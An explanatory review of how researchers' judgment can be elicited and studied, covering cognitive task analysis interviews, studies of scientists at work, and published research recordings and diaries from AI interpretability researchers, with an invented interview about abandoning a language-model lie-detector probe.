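These instructions don't specify when an answer is good enough. In *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015) tried to find out by analysing recordings of eight interviews by one expert interviewer. In them, six researchers in the biological sciences described how they conduct scientific inquiry. The interviewer used a related method of going through a task step by step.

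The interviewer spoke 473 times and, in 171 of those turns, paraphrased the researcher to check their understanding, far more often than the published guides recommend. The interviewer asked for the steps of a task 78 times and the criteria behind a choice 68 times, but asked for the alternatives only 19 times. Koh and colleagues suspect that researchers had often already mentioned them.

When a researcher used a verb such as "determine" or "decide", the interviewer usually asked what the alternatives were or how to choose between them. A good answer about how to choose tended to contain "if" and "then". Without those words, the answer was probably too abstract to follow, and the interviewer asked again. A guide that Koh and colleagues cite gives similar advice about phrases like "my gut told me", which suggest that the expert has skipped part of the procedure.

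The interviewer also challenged researchers with plausible accounts they had not given, such as that they did one step and never the other. When correcting these accounts, researchers sometimes revealed a decision they had left out. All of these techniques come from one interviewer's habits, though Koh and colleagues also consulted three experienced practitioners.

### An invented interview about dropping a project

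Suppose an alignment researcher spent six weeks building a lie detector for language models and then dropped the project. Her detector was a probe, a simple program that uses the numerical activity inside a model to predict whether the model is lying. When an interviewer asks why she stopped, she says, "It wasn't working, and I had better things to do." People could say this about almost any abandoned project, so a learner can't do much with it.

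In the first pass, she tells the story. The probe was right 94% of the time in the first week. In the third week, its accuracy fell to 61% on a new collection of lies, where guessing would have given 50%. She made several improvements to the training data and gave up in week six. When the interviewer asks what happened before this, she mentions a similar project the previous year that she had "let drag on".

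On the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back and says that the expert stopped because the accuracy fell. The expert replies that the fall hadn't worried her much, because first attempts rarely work on new data. She stopped three weeks later, on a day when the probe's accuracy on the new collection was the highest it had ever been. So the interviewer had misplaced the turning point, and "it wasn't working" was at best a poor summary of why she stopped.

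On the third pass, the interviewer asks what she noticed that day. She had improved the training data three times, each time by adding examples of one kind of lie. Each time, the probe got better at detecting only that kind, though she had expected at least one of the changes to help with others. She also remembers a test from the same week. The probe did almost as well when it read only the model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words into meaning, so it was probably picking up on wording.

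She had considered building a much larger collection of lies. But she wanted a detector that would catch kinds of lying nobody had thought of, and she could not have tested for that with more examples of familiar lies.

On the last pass, the interviewer asks what she would have done if one change had also helped with a kind of lie she hadn't added. She says she would have continued for at least another month. The interviewer then asks what she would have done if the first result had been 70% instead of 94%. She says she would have tested the first layer straight away, but the high score had made her careless. Asked what a novice would have done, she says a novice would probably have kept adding examples, because the overall number went up every time.

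A learner now has a rule to try that wasn't in the first answer, which is to consider stopping when every fix helps only with the case it was designed for. The first answer also left out the test to run and the reason to run it early when a first result looks very good.

Her files could confirm when she ran each test and what the scores were, but not that the pattern in the scores made her stop. She may have been tired, or remembered the previous year's project and wanted an excuse to leave this one. Her answers to the "what if?" questions are predictions about her own behaviour, and they could also be wrong.

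### Applied cognitive task analysis

Conducting an interview like this well takes practice. The US Navy wanted simpler methods that its instructors could use, so Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to develop some. The result, applied cognitive task analysis, has three techniques that people can use together or separately.

In a task diagram, the expert breaks a task into three to six steps and says which ones require difficult thinking. This gives the interviewer an overview of unfamiliar work, usually in 20 minutes or less. A researcher might list choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next, and mark everything except running the experiment as difficult. The interviewer could then spend the rest of the time on those four steps.

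In a knowledge audit, the interviewer collects short examples instead of one long story, because new interviewers find it hard to get an expert to choose a suitable incident. Each question covers one aspect of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly, predicting what will happen, improvising, or knowing when equipment is misleading. After each example, the interviewer asks what cues and strategies the expert used and why this part of the work is difficult.

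In the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies the incident. The expert works through a realistic scenario, which can be just a written description, and then identifies its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks how the expert understood the situation, which cues mattered, and what mistakes a less experienced person might make. In the invented example, an interviewer could give other researchers the first three weeks of results from the lie detector and ask what they would do next.

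Militello tested whether beginners could use these techniques. Psychology graduate students attended a six-hour workshop, after which 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and cognitive psychologists rated the students' work. The students had collected relevant, accurate information about how the experts thought and turned it into training materials. Militello's summary of the results doesn't include a comparison with students who interviewed experts without the techniques, so it doesn't show whether the techniques were responsible.

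### Objections and practitioners' replies

The critical decision method relies on retrospective reports, which are often unreliable, from experts who already know how the incident turned out. In reply, Militello cites studies in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after their first interview. This suggests the accounts are stable, but people can consistently repeat a mistaken story, especially once they have told it in detail to an interviewer.

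Simulation works better because the expert has to decide before learning the outcome. Interviewers can also record the work and review the recording with the expert. In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, an expert inserted a catheter into a mannequin while explaining the procedure as if to a first-year trainee. The expert then went through the steps from memory, adding any they had left out, and finally reviewed the video with an interviewer. A researcher's screen recording or experiment logs could serve the same purpose as the video.

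Interviewers can also suggest answers that experts then accept. Someone who asked the invented researcher, "Did you stop because the probe didn't work on new data?" would probably have got a yes, and might never have learned about the three fixes. Frequent paraphrasing carries some of the same risk, because experts can easily agree with a version that is nearly right. Telling them to expect mistakes, as Brown and colleagues recommend, should make them more willing to object.

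Researchers differ on how much interviewers should know. Brown and colleagues want them to become "quasi-experts" who can follow the work and use its vocabulary. Koh and colleagues say the interviewer is usually not an expert in the task, to avoid bias. An outsider is more likely to ask about something that everyone in the field takes for granted. In alignment research, though, an outsider might not realise that a probe reading the first layer is a bad sign, and would have no reason to ask about it.

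Experts also disagree. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, a study based on simulated emergencies, analysed 64 interview transcripts and found that anaesthesiologists had interpreted and managed the same case differently. Brown and colleagues describe a common view among CTA researchers that experts may reach different but equally valid decisions from the same information. That is reasonable when several courses of action would work, but sometimes one expert is wrong, and the interviews alone can't show which.

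The cricothyrotomy study allows a rough estimate of how many experts are enough. With prompting, each surgeon described about 66% of the steps and missed 34%. If their omissions were independent, three surgeons would all miss a given step with probability 0.34³, about 4%, so together they would cover 96% of the steps. Without prompting, when each surgeon missed 56%, three would cover about 82%. Both estimates are probably too high, because steps that become automatic for one surgeon are likely to become automatic for others.

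*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests interviewing more than 15 experts in most cases, though interviewers can use saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new, as a guide. Saturation is a practical stopping rule, but interviewers who follow it can still miss something that all the experts leave out. Some specialties in alignment may not have 15 people with a long record of choosing projects.

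Interviewing experts this way takes time. Power and Alison recorded over 51 hours of interviews with 31 people, about 100 minutes each. Preparing to interview people in a new field can take several weeks, according to Militello, and the interviews produce large amounts of unstructured notes that someone has to analyse. The surgical framework allows three to six months for a cognitive task analysis. Applied cognitive task analysis reduces the work by having interviewers fill in a table as they go, but it loses some detail.

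The lack of an answer key is the most serious difficulty for research judgment. To show that CTA findings are valid, Militello cites, among other evidence, a study in which an independent group of nurses judged findings from interviews with other nurses to be accurate, useful and specific. The interviews also revealed skills that existing training materials did not cover. But the second group of nurses may have shared the first group's mistaken beliefs. Militello accepts that the usual measures of reliability and validity are hard to apply to interviews, and says practitioners are still working out how to describe rigour in them.

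If experienced nurses say that a certain sign precedes an infection, someone can check whether it does. The invented researcher will probably never find out whether another month would have produced a working lie detector. Brown and colleagues say that the role of CTA interviewers is to try to understand how an expert reached a choice, not to judge whether it was valid. This makes sense for describing expertise, but a learner also needs to know whether the choice was good. In practice, learners have to rely on the researcher's wider record, which reflects luck, resources and collaborators as well as judgment.

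### The BC Protocol

Developers of language models also want experts' reasoning, because they train models on written examples of it. Zou and Xu argue that experts who write these examples alone tend to give polished conclusions and skip the steps that led to them. Their BC Protocol replaces solo writing with a recorded conversation between a domain expert and a "knowledge engineer", who is good at questioning but has less experience of the domain. It is named after Bo Zou, who asks the questions, and Chao Xu, the expert, whose domain is narrative fiction.

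The pair first agree what to discuss, then talk through one of the expert's decisions as equals, and either may challenge the other. When the expert appears to jump to a conclusion, the knowledge engineer asks about the missing step. For the most demanding questions, the engineer changes one of the expert's unstated assumptions and asks them to reason through the decision again. This resembles the "what if?" sweep of the critical decision method, but can happen at any point. Afterwards, the pair transcribe the recording and edit it into examples of reasoning. Zou and Xu say an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 examples.

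Interviewers put more weight on choosing the right people than on following a procedure. Both participants must care more about the truth than about looking clever, and the questioner must notice when a plausible argument has a gap. Ideally, the questioner knows enough to follow the expert's vocabulary but not enough to share all of the expert's assumptions.

Zou and Xu compared 20 examples from their conversations with 20 that Xu had written alone. Three language models from different companies rated each example on five qualities without being told which method had produced it. The conversations scored higher for how natural the reasoning process seemed, averaging 4.80 against 1.30, and every conversation example scored higher than every solo example on this quality. Conversations also tended to contain more complete reasoning and more consideration of alternatives, but these differences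 were not statistically significant. Xu's solo writing packed in significantly more information.

This is weak evidence that questioning draws out tacit judgment, because one set of examples was spoken with a partner and the other was written alone. Transcribed speech contains hesitations and changes of mind, which could make it seem more natural with or without a partner. Reasoning that sounds natural may also be an inaccurate account of how Xu made the decision. A good questioner might even help an expert invent a more convincing story.

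The protocol was also tested only with the two people who designed it, and the same person was the expert in all 40 examples. The results therefore can't show whether it would work for others, or whether choosing the right people matters more than the procedure, since neither varied. Recording Xu thinking aloud alone about similar decisions would help separate the effect of Zou's questions from the effect of speaking.

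## What have studies of working scientists found about their judgment?

Scientists in very different fields face much the same decisions during a project, but rely on specialised knowledge to make them. Psychologists and education researchers have interviewed scientists, recorded them at work and reconstructed their discoveries from notebooks. These researchers have been better at identifying the decisions than at explaining what makes someone good at making them.

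### Twenty-nine decisions

For *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020), Price, Kim and colleagues interviewed 52 scientists, engineers and doctors. They used 22 informal interviews to draft a list of the decisions that experts make. People who supervised beginners were especially helpful because they had seen the mistakes beginners make.

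The researchers then refined the list through 31 more structured interviews, using a shortened version of the critical decision method. Each expert spent about an hour describing how they had solved a real problem from their work, such as a research question, an engineering design or a difficult diagnosis.

The final list had 29 decisions. All of them had come up by the fifth structured interview, and the average interview included 85% of them. These are some of the decisions closest to research taste:

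| Decision | Share of structured interviews that included it |
|---|---|
| Which features of the problem are important? | 100% |
| How well is this approach working? | 94% |
| Which parts are most difficult or uncertain? | 90% |
| Does this opportunity fit my expertise? | 77% |
| Is this information believable? | 77% |
| Is the problem solvable and worth pursuing? | 74% |
| Is this unexpected result significant? | 71% |
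| What is important in the field? | 61% |

The order in which experts made these decisions varied. Some began by asking what was important, and others began with a curious observation. They often went back to earlier decisions when they learned something new. But they all adopted a "predictive framework" early on, meaning a mental model of the problem's main features and how those features affect one another. This is close to what Nanda calls a conceptual framework. For example, an ecologist had a model of how environmental conditions and genetic differences affect migration, which she used to choose datasets and to interpret changes in migration patterns.

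Price and colleagues recorded which decisions experts made, but not how they made them. They argue that people are more likely to remember choosing between two actions than why they chose one. For example, a doctor said his team had reconsidered a diagnosis because the patient seemed honest. He may have misremembered the reason, but the team's further tests confirm that they did reconsider. Recording only the decisions is a sensible response to Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-report, but it leaves out what a learner most needs, which is how to make those decisions, such as whether a particular anomaly matters.

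The similarity between fields is also partly a result of how the researchers wrote the list. They shortened it from 42 decisions to 29, in part by combining versions of the same decision from different fields. Some of the resulting decisions, such as "What information is needed?", are general enough to come up outside science.

The experts also chose problems they had eventually solved. Almost all described dead ends along the way. One biologist switched to a different strain of the organism she was studying because the first kept crawling off the plate, and said she might have tried harder with it if she had really needed that strain. But the interviews did not cover abandoned projects. Price and colleagues expect that unsuccessful projects would involve fewer of these decisions, or worse choices, but they would need to study failures to find out.

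### How theorists find projects

Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert processes visible*, looked more closely at how researchers get ideas. They interviewed 11 theoretical physicists about one recently completed project each. Each physicist divided the project into about ten stages, then went back over each stage in more detail. The team identified 128 statements about assumptions and 87 analogies.

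In nine of the interviews, physicists described getting an idea for a new project by finding an assumption they could change. For example, a cosmologist reading a paper about the motion of galaxies noticed that its model applied only to spherical ones. She decided to find out whether the result also held for other shapes, such as discs. A string theorist noticed that other physicists had assumed wormholes do not rotate, and asked whether rotation would make their openings larger or smaller.

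Physicists tended to make their models more complicated when looking for ideas, and simpler when planning the work or doing calculations. How much they simplified depended partly on taste. One biophysicist treated a cell as a box because she disliked projects where the only way to get an answer was to run a simulation for 32 days.

A learner could copy the first part of this method by listing a paper's assumptions and asking what would happen if each were false. But most papers make many assumptions, and few are worth a project. Verostek and colleagues asked physicists about projects they had completed, so the interviews contain little about assumptions the physicists noticed but didn't pursue. Comparing those with the assumptions they did pursue would be more useful for learning taste.

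In six of the interviews, physicists said that analogies had also given them new ideas or changed their research questions. One physicist had been struggling with an equation and put it aside. While reading a laser textbook for an unrelated project, he saw the same equation and realised that he could make a laser out of his own system. Another had spent two years on a problem about optical circuits. He solved it within days of noticing that it resembled a method from a different area of physics.

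Both of these physicists noticed the analogy by chance, which required them to know the equation or method already. But physicists also looked for analogies deliberately, for instance by finding a simpler problem that someone had already solved, and a beginner can practise doing this.

The interviews revealed less about some of the most subtle judgments. An astrophysicist said he chose his approximations "based on experience and judgment". He knew from solving similar equations that he could drop "certain terms of certain types under certain circumstances". The interviewer whom Koh and colleagues studied would probably have asked which terms and which circumstances.

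### Experts outside their specialty

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tested how much of an expert's judgment would be useful in another field. They gave the same problem to four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had published a similar amount overall, but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

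Participants had to explain the spacing effect, the finding that people remember things better when they spread out their study. They chose between two theories. One was that spreading out study links a memory to more varied surroundings and moods, so some are more likely to match those of the test. The other was that the mind forgets information more slowly if it has come up at long intervals before, because it expects to need it again after a long gap.

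Participants thought aloud as they designed experiments on a computer, predicted the results and then saw simulated outcomes. They could change six variables, such as the time between study sessions and the delay before the test, which allowed almost 400,000 combinations. They had up to 40 minutes and could use each result to plan the next experiment.

Schunn and Anderson expected all the psychologists to have certain general skills, such as varying only what was relevant to the theories, keeping other conditions the same between experiments, and ignoring tiny differences in the data. They expected only the memory researchers to have certain other skills, such as avoiding tests so easy that everyone remembers everything or so hard that nobody remembers anything, because either would hide the effect.

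The results suggested that psychologists use many general skills and that bright undergraduates lack many of them. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, adds that some general skills were not limited to scientists. These findings are encouraging for learners who have access only to experts in other specialties. But both groups of experts were psychologists, and the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed real differences between them.

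Schunn and Anderson also describe a 1983 study that compared specialists with other experts, in which Voss and colleagues asked people how they would increase crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. Chemists did no better than undergraduates. Both groups spent little time on the problem and proposed many concrete solutions.

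In 1993, Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from outside sensory psychology planned as systematically as specialists did. But specialists rated the outsiders' designs much worse, apparently because the designs, though logical, were unlikely to work in practice. A physicist moving into AI alignment could have the same trouble and might not realise it unless a specialist pointed out the practical problems.

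### Researchers using AI tools

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the start of a project by having 15 participants think aloud. Eleven were doctoral students, and the group's fields ranged from neuroscience to the history of industrial labour. Each began with a paper close to their own field, then used AI tools to find related work, compare possible directions and suggest research questions. The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

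All 15 participants used signs of credibility to judge what they found. They tended to trust a paper more if they knew and respected the author's earlier work. Otherwise, they looked at things like the methods, the number of citations and where the paper had appeared. One participant judged a graph by comparing its error bars and number of data points with those from their own past projects. A novice could quickly learn to check error bars, but would need much longer to learn what they usually look like in the field.

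Seven participants worried that the tools sounded confident whether or not there was a clear answer. Nine said they made important judgments themselves, such as whether a claim was correct or relevant. Ten used the tools only for supporting tasks like organising papers and summarising.

The sessions included questionnaires and an interview as well as thinking aloud, so some of this evidence is what participants said about their habits, which may differ from what they do. Gautam and colleagues use one participant as an example of restricting AI to low-stakes tasks, but she said she had used it for "finding a research gap", which is a large part of choosing a problem.

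### Laboratory meetings

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories at an American university. In *How scientists think*, he explains that he first spent four months getting to know the scientists and looking for when they came up with new ideas. He found that they often did so at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presented recent work and colleagues suggested other explanations and experiments.

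Dunbar recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after. By the end of the year, he had followed 19 projects. In one of them, the scientists made a discovery during a recorded meeting, so the tape captured their reasoning before anyone knew the outcome.

Scientists at these meetings were already talking through their work, so Dunbar did not need to ask them to think aloud. This avoids one source of reactivity, but it doesn't capture everything a scientist was thinking. Someone presenting to their boss may explain their reasoning more neatly than they would alone, and may keep a weak idea to themselves.

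Dunbar found that scientists often could not remember the steps they had taken to develop a concept. He concluded that the meetings showed how ideas developed more accurately and completely than interviews, laboratory notebooks or papers did. His finding is a reason for caution about the interviews with physicists, who were recalling projects that could last months or years.

The recordings also captured how scientists reacted to surprises. Baker (1994), in *Use of Unexpected Findings*, notes that many earlier experiments had found that people doing science-like tasks ignore results that contradict their hypotheses, but other research had found that people focus on what they did not expect.

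According to Times Higher Education, more than half of the experiments discussed in Dunbar's recordings from the laboratories he studied had unexpected results. The share among all the laboratories' experiments may be lower, because scientists may be more likely to discuss results they find puzzling.

*How Science Really Happens* (2009), a summary of a magazine article about Dunbar's work, describes how scientists usually responded to surprising results. They first suspected a fault in the experiment, so they checked the equipment and repeated the work. Often the surprising result disappeared. If it didn't, they discussed what it might mean with colleagues, though some gave up instead. In a magazine report quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, Dunbar says it was not uncommon for someone to spend a month on a project and then discard all the data because they made no sense.

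Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings of scientists, including comparisons within one organism, between organisms and with things outside biology. One scientist compared the Ebola and herpes viruses to explain why Ebola was better for studying a particular question.

*Kevin Dunbar: Unexpected Science*, a summary of a 2010 talk, reports that laboratories not making progress tended to rely on close analogies, such as using one finding about *E. coli* bacteria to explain another. Perhaps more distant analogies would have helped them. But with only four laboratories to compare, other differences between them could easily explain why some made progress and others didn't.

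Scientists who discuss an unexpected finding do not always agree on a conclusion. *Sources of scientific creativity* counted 67 group exchanges about unexpected findings at a Korean public research institute. Scientists reasoned together in 40 of these, and more than two of them agreed on a conclusion in 23. A learner who heard only the final explanation would miss the disagreements and might think the answer had been more obvious than it was.

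### What notebooks add to papers

Most researchers learn about other people's work by reading papers, which are a poor guide to how the work was done. In his 1963 talk *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that papers misrepresent the thinking behind discoveries, though he did not mean that scientists fake their results. He objected to the standard order of a paper, which puts the results before the discussion of what they mean. This order suggests that scientists collect facts with an open mind and then draw conclusions, when they usually need a hypothesis to know which facts to collect.

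A laboratory notebook can correct some of this, because it records experiments in the order the scientist did them, including those that failed. The historian Frederic Holmes used the notebooks of the biochemist Hans Krebs to reconstruct how Krebs discovered, in the early 1930s, the way the liver makes urea. He also interviewed Krebs about the work.

Krebs was testing how different substances affected slices of liver when he found that the amino acid ornithine greatly increased the amount of urea the slices produced from ammonia. He had not expected this, and he needed further experiments to work out that ornithine was part of a repeating cycle of reactions. Someone who knows the cycle can easily forget that Krebs was not looking for it.

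Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, who also helped develop the model of thinking aloud, used this history to write a computer program called KEKADA in 1988. The program proposed experiments, compared the results with its predictions and followed up those that differed. Its line of research resembled Krebs's, which suggests that stated rules, combined with enough background knowledge, could account for much of what he did.

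Schunn and Anderson point out that a rule to investigate surprising results is useless to someone who doesn't know the field well enough to be surprised. A beginner who copied this rule from Krebs might miss an important anomaly, or spend weeks on a result that any biochemist would have expected.

KEKADA also doesn't show that Krebs followed the same rules. Kulkarni and Simon already knew which path they wanted to reproduce, and different rules could have led to it. The notebooks could help them check the order of the experiments, but a notebook entry may not record why someone chose an experiment or what else they considered.

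### Comparing the methods

David Klahr and Simon compared several ways of studying discovery in a 1999 review. These included historical research, laboratory experiments, observation of scientists and computer models. They argued that the methods complement one another and have led to similar conclusions. The studies here have different strengths too:

| Method | Example | What it captures well | Main weakness |
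|---|---|---|---|
| Interview after a project | Verostek and colleagues, with 11 physicists | Decisions over a whole project | Relies on memory and usually covers projects that worked |
| Thinking aloud on a set task | Schunn and Anderson, with 10 psychologists and 30 students | Small decisions, and differences between people given the same problem | Participants do not choose the problem |
| Observation | Dunbar, in four laboratories | Reactions to results before anyone knows the outcome | Takes a long time and misses private thinking |
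| Notebook | Holmes's work on Krebs | The order of experiments, including failures | Often leaves out reasons and alternatives |
| Computer model | KEKADA | Whether a set of stated rules could produce the work | Cannot establish that the scientist used those rules |

Combining methods helps most when their weaknesses differ. For example, a physicist looking back might remember a sudden analogy because it makes a good story, and forget the months of calculation that mattered more. But Dunbar recorded biologists using analogies as they worked, so analogies can't just be something scientists add in hindsight. An observer may also struggle to tell whether one laboratory handles a problem better than another, because their problems differ. An experimenter can give everyone the same problem, but then can't observe the months of work in which a scientist's judgment might make a difference.

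### Choosing a problem

Most of these studies show more about how experts solve problems than how they choose them. Verostek and colleagues note that much research on expert physicists uses well-defined, introductory problems. Researchers who study other experts often set the problems too. For example, *MEttLE* describes a study in which two experienced electrical engineers each solved three estimation problems. The researchers filmed the engineers and interviewed them about their work, but the engineers did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

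Studies of real projects contain only a little more about the choice of what to work on. In the interviews by Price and colleagues, experts mentioned importance less often when someone else had assigned the problem or when its importance was obvious, as in medicine. Dunbar selected projects that had just started or were about to start, so he could follow the work closely, but by then the scientists had probably made most of their decisions about what to work on. Participants in the AI study proposed research questions, but they started from a paper and did not have to spend the next year on any of their ideas.

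Verostek and colleagues came across some of the reasons physicists go ahead with a project, including confidence in their own ability, students' excitement about the idea, and whether they could do the work with a distant collaborator. They noticed similarities between the physicists' reasons but chose to focus on assumptions and analogies.

These reasons suggest that a project can be a good choice for one researcher and a bad one for another. A learner who copies an expert's choice of problem may not have the same skills, students or collaborators. Knowing which other problems the expert rejected and why would help, but people rarely write papers about projects they decided not to do. To study this part of research taste, someone would need to record the options and the reasons before the researcher chose, then follow what happened.

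## What do recorded research sessions and public diaries show?

A process record is a recording or diary that a researcher makes during a project, before knowing how it will turn out. It can capture wasted days and mistaken ideas that would never appear in a paper. A few alignment researchers have published process records, and mathematicians have published much larger ones. Readers can learn a lot from them about how research goes wrong and how long it takes, but less about why the researcher chose one step over another, because people rarely stop to explain their choices unless someone asks.

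### Nanda's recorded session

In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) filmed himself investigating whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, can work out the order of its input without being given it. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Designers usually add a positional embedding to each token to mark its place in the sequence. Nanda left these embeddings out and trained a tiny transformer to output the previous token, which requires information about order. He found that a two-layer network could work out the positions.

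One viewer guessed that this was possible only because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The first token can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens, and so on, which gives the network a way to count. Nanda agreed that the problem would otherwise be symmetric.

Nanda wanted to show how long things take, how often they go wrong and what he does when he is confused. He spent 15 minutes on loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a network's error during training. A commenter later suggested that the cause was how Nanda's code set the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. The code multiplied the rate by whichever was larger, 1 or one hundredth of the step number, and the commenter thought it should have used the smaller. With the larger, the multiplier stays at 1 for the first 100 steps and then keeps growing, so by step 1,000 the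 rate is ten times too high. That would explain why training went well for a while and then got worse. A follow-up comment reported that changing "max" to "min" in the code made the error curve much smoother.

An experienced researcher can debug for 15 minutes and still leave a one-word mistake in the code, which novices may find reassuring. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao describes first assuming that constantly fixing "stupid" problems was a sign of inexperience, then deciding that it takes up most of the time in any cutting-edge machine learning research. The recorded debugging is also unusually good practice material, because viewers can write down their own suspicions and check them against the probable cause.

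Logan Riggs commented that five people had watched the recording together, pausing it to predict what would happen next. They enjoyed it and asked for a second part, which isn't evidence that they got better at research. (Whether this kind of prediction teaches anything is a separate question.)

Another viewer, Garrett Baker, was more specific about what he had learned from the video. In his own experiments, he had been plotting graphs and multiplying matrices without any theory of how the network did its task, so when he got an interesting picture he didn't know what to do with it. Nanda replied that forming hypotheses is good, but much easier once you have some "surface area" on a problem, meaning a partial picture that includes a list of confusing observations and some things to investigate next. He added that trying a standard set of tools without a hypothesis is also valid, though harder.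 Baker's lesson was reasonable but stricter than Nanda's own view, and Baker found this out only because he could ask.

Baker's one criticism was that Nanda didn't explain the code that Copilot, an AI programming tool, filled in for him. Accepting a suggestion is a decision, but a researcher can do it with one keystroke and without saying anything. Recordings of people using today's more capable AI tools probably have bigger gaps of this kind.

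Nanda chose the question because it was small and would make a good recording, and he said he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too much of a mess. Viewers therefore don't see him choose between serious projects or give one up. Commenters pointed him to an earlier paper he hadn't seen, which had found the same effect in various networks and datasets. Not searching for previous work first may have been sensible for a short demonstration, but viewers can't tell whether he chose not to or didn't think of it.

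### Reconstructing a project from notes

Nanda has also used his notes to write a detailed account of a longer project, whose main results took about 20 hours. He was studying a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and wanted to know how it kept track of the board.

He first compared two games that were identical except for the last move. Copying a single neuron's activity from one game to the other restored 75% of the difference he was trying to explain. The positions in which this neuron was most active made sense only if he swapped black and white every turn, which suggested that the network was tracking "my" pieces and "their" pieces instead of colours. This would explain why simple probes trained to find black and white pieces had worked badly.

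His instinct was to check more neurons before going further. But he was trying to be decisive and was late for work, so he started training a new probe straight away, and it worked.

Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he thought of swapping the colours. He believes the idea came partly from noticing that the neuron's activity alternated within each game. He had noticed earlier that some parts of the network attended only to every second move, but hadn't realised that this mattered. His notes record the moment he saw what the idea implied for probes, but not where the idea came from. This is roughly what Ericsson and Simon's model predicts, since people can report a thought but not the processing that produced it.

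The published account also has a clear storyline that the work itself may not have had, and Nanda calls the account "somewhat stylised". He says he was probably lucky and warns that working so fast may be a bad idea for beginners.

At least one other researcher has worked on Othello in a similar way. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes replicating earlier work by Nanda and Kenneth Li, then spending 16 hours over two days looking for new features in a network trained on a smaller, 6-by-6 board. Nanda had published results and software as well as an account of his process, so it is hard to know how much the account contributed.

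### Before and after a paper

Learners can sometimes compare records from different stages of the same work. In Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, researchers informally discuss their early ideas for reverse-engineering neural networks. They made the videos for colleagues elsewhere, asked viewers to treat them like talks on early results at a group meeting, and said errors were very possible. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a more polished paper, later superseded the ideas in the first couple of videos.

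Nanda, who had worked on that paper, then recorded himself reading it. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he talks for three hours about which parts he thinks people underrate, which are a bit of a waste of time, and which do or don't replicate. Authors can hardly put such judgments in the paper itself. These are his own opinions, and he says his co-authors may disagree with any of them.

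Someone who watched the early videos, read the paper and then watched the walkthrough could see which ideas survived, but would still have to ask why the others didn't.

### Thomas Kwa's research journal

Diaries can cover weeks of work, which would be too long to watch on video. Kwa started *Thomas Kwa's research journal* in November 2023, planning to write about his successes and failures roughly every day. He thought junior AI safety researchers got poor feedback on their work and were probably repeating one another's mistakes. He hoped readers would give him advice or compare their own process with his. He had six loosely connected projects at the time, and readers can follow three of his decisions through the entries from 12 November to 5 December.

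The first was about KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Kwa and his collaborator Adrià Garriga-Alonso wanted to understand how KataGo plans, and were trying to make it choose the worst move instead of the best by changing only a small part of its network. Early results looked very promising, but Kwa suspected that the network was doing something trivial, such as always playing in the corner. So on 13 November he adapted existing software to look at its moves, and found that it was always playing in one of two corners.

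Kwa wrote that he wished he had checked earlier, because reaching this point had taken about 14 days of work. He thought he could rescue the project by banning moves near the edge of the board in the next training run, but the next day he put it aside to work on something else. He doesn't mention it again in these entries.

A reader learns that looking at the moves took less than a day and that Kwa had guessed what was wrong before he looked. This is more useful than general advice to look at your data, because it gives some idea of how much a researcher can lose by skipping the check. But Kwa doesn't say when he first became suspicious, or why he acted on it that day rather than a week earlier. He may have needed most of the 14 days to produce a network worth checking. He also doesn't explain why he stopped working on a project he thought he could fix.

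### The two-edge circuit

Kwa's next project was a program for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Researchers often draw a circuit as a set of components joined by edges, along which information passes. The program was meant to identify the edges a network didn't need. Kwa tested it on a network that other researchers had built to reverse a sequence by a known procedure. The correct circuit had 11 edges, but the program found one with only two that performed almost perfectly.

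He suspected a bug and wrote "more and more tests", but the program was working. It tested whether an edge mattered by replacing the information passing along that edge with information from a different input. One component of this network produced the same output for every valid input, and the positional information was always the same too. Replacing them with copies from another input changed nothing, so the program treated the edges carrying them as unnecessary.

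Kwa wrote on 5 December that he had spent much of the previous week confused about this. His previous entry was on 28 November, so he wrote nothing during the week when a running record would have been most useful, and summarised it after he knew the answer. He doesn't describe the tests or their order, or say what made him consider that the result might be right. Even someone who means to write every day can end up giving a retrospective report, perhaps because being stuck leaves little energy for writing.

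He seems to have doubted this result sooner than the one from KataGo. He may have learned from his earlier mistake, but a simpler explanation is that this time he knew what the correct answer was supposed to be.

### A doubt about the whole direction

The third decision was whether finding circuits was worthwhile. On 15 November, Kwa wondered if he could remove a dangerous ability from a model by finding the circuit responsible and disabling it. Ten days later, he drew a diagram of how different research directions might lead to useful results. He concluded that better ways of finding circuits were likely to be useful because they had several applications, including removing dangerous abilities.

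On 28 November, Kwa found a paper whose method already removed specific knowledge from models, using an improved version of the technique he was working on. He estimated that this was over half of what he had hoped to achieve eventually. After discussing it with Buck Shlegeris, a more senior alignment researcher, he thought that anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model should perhaps work on that directly, instead of developing tools for understanding networks and hoping they help. He thought he would have to choose between the two goals.

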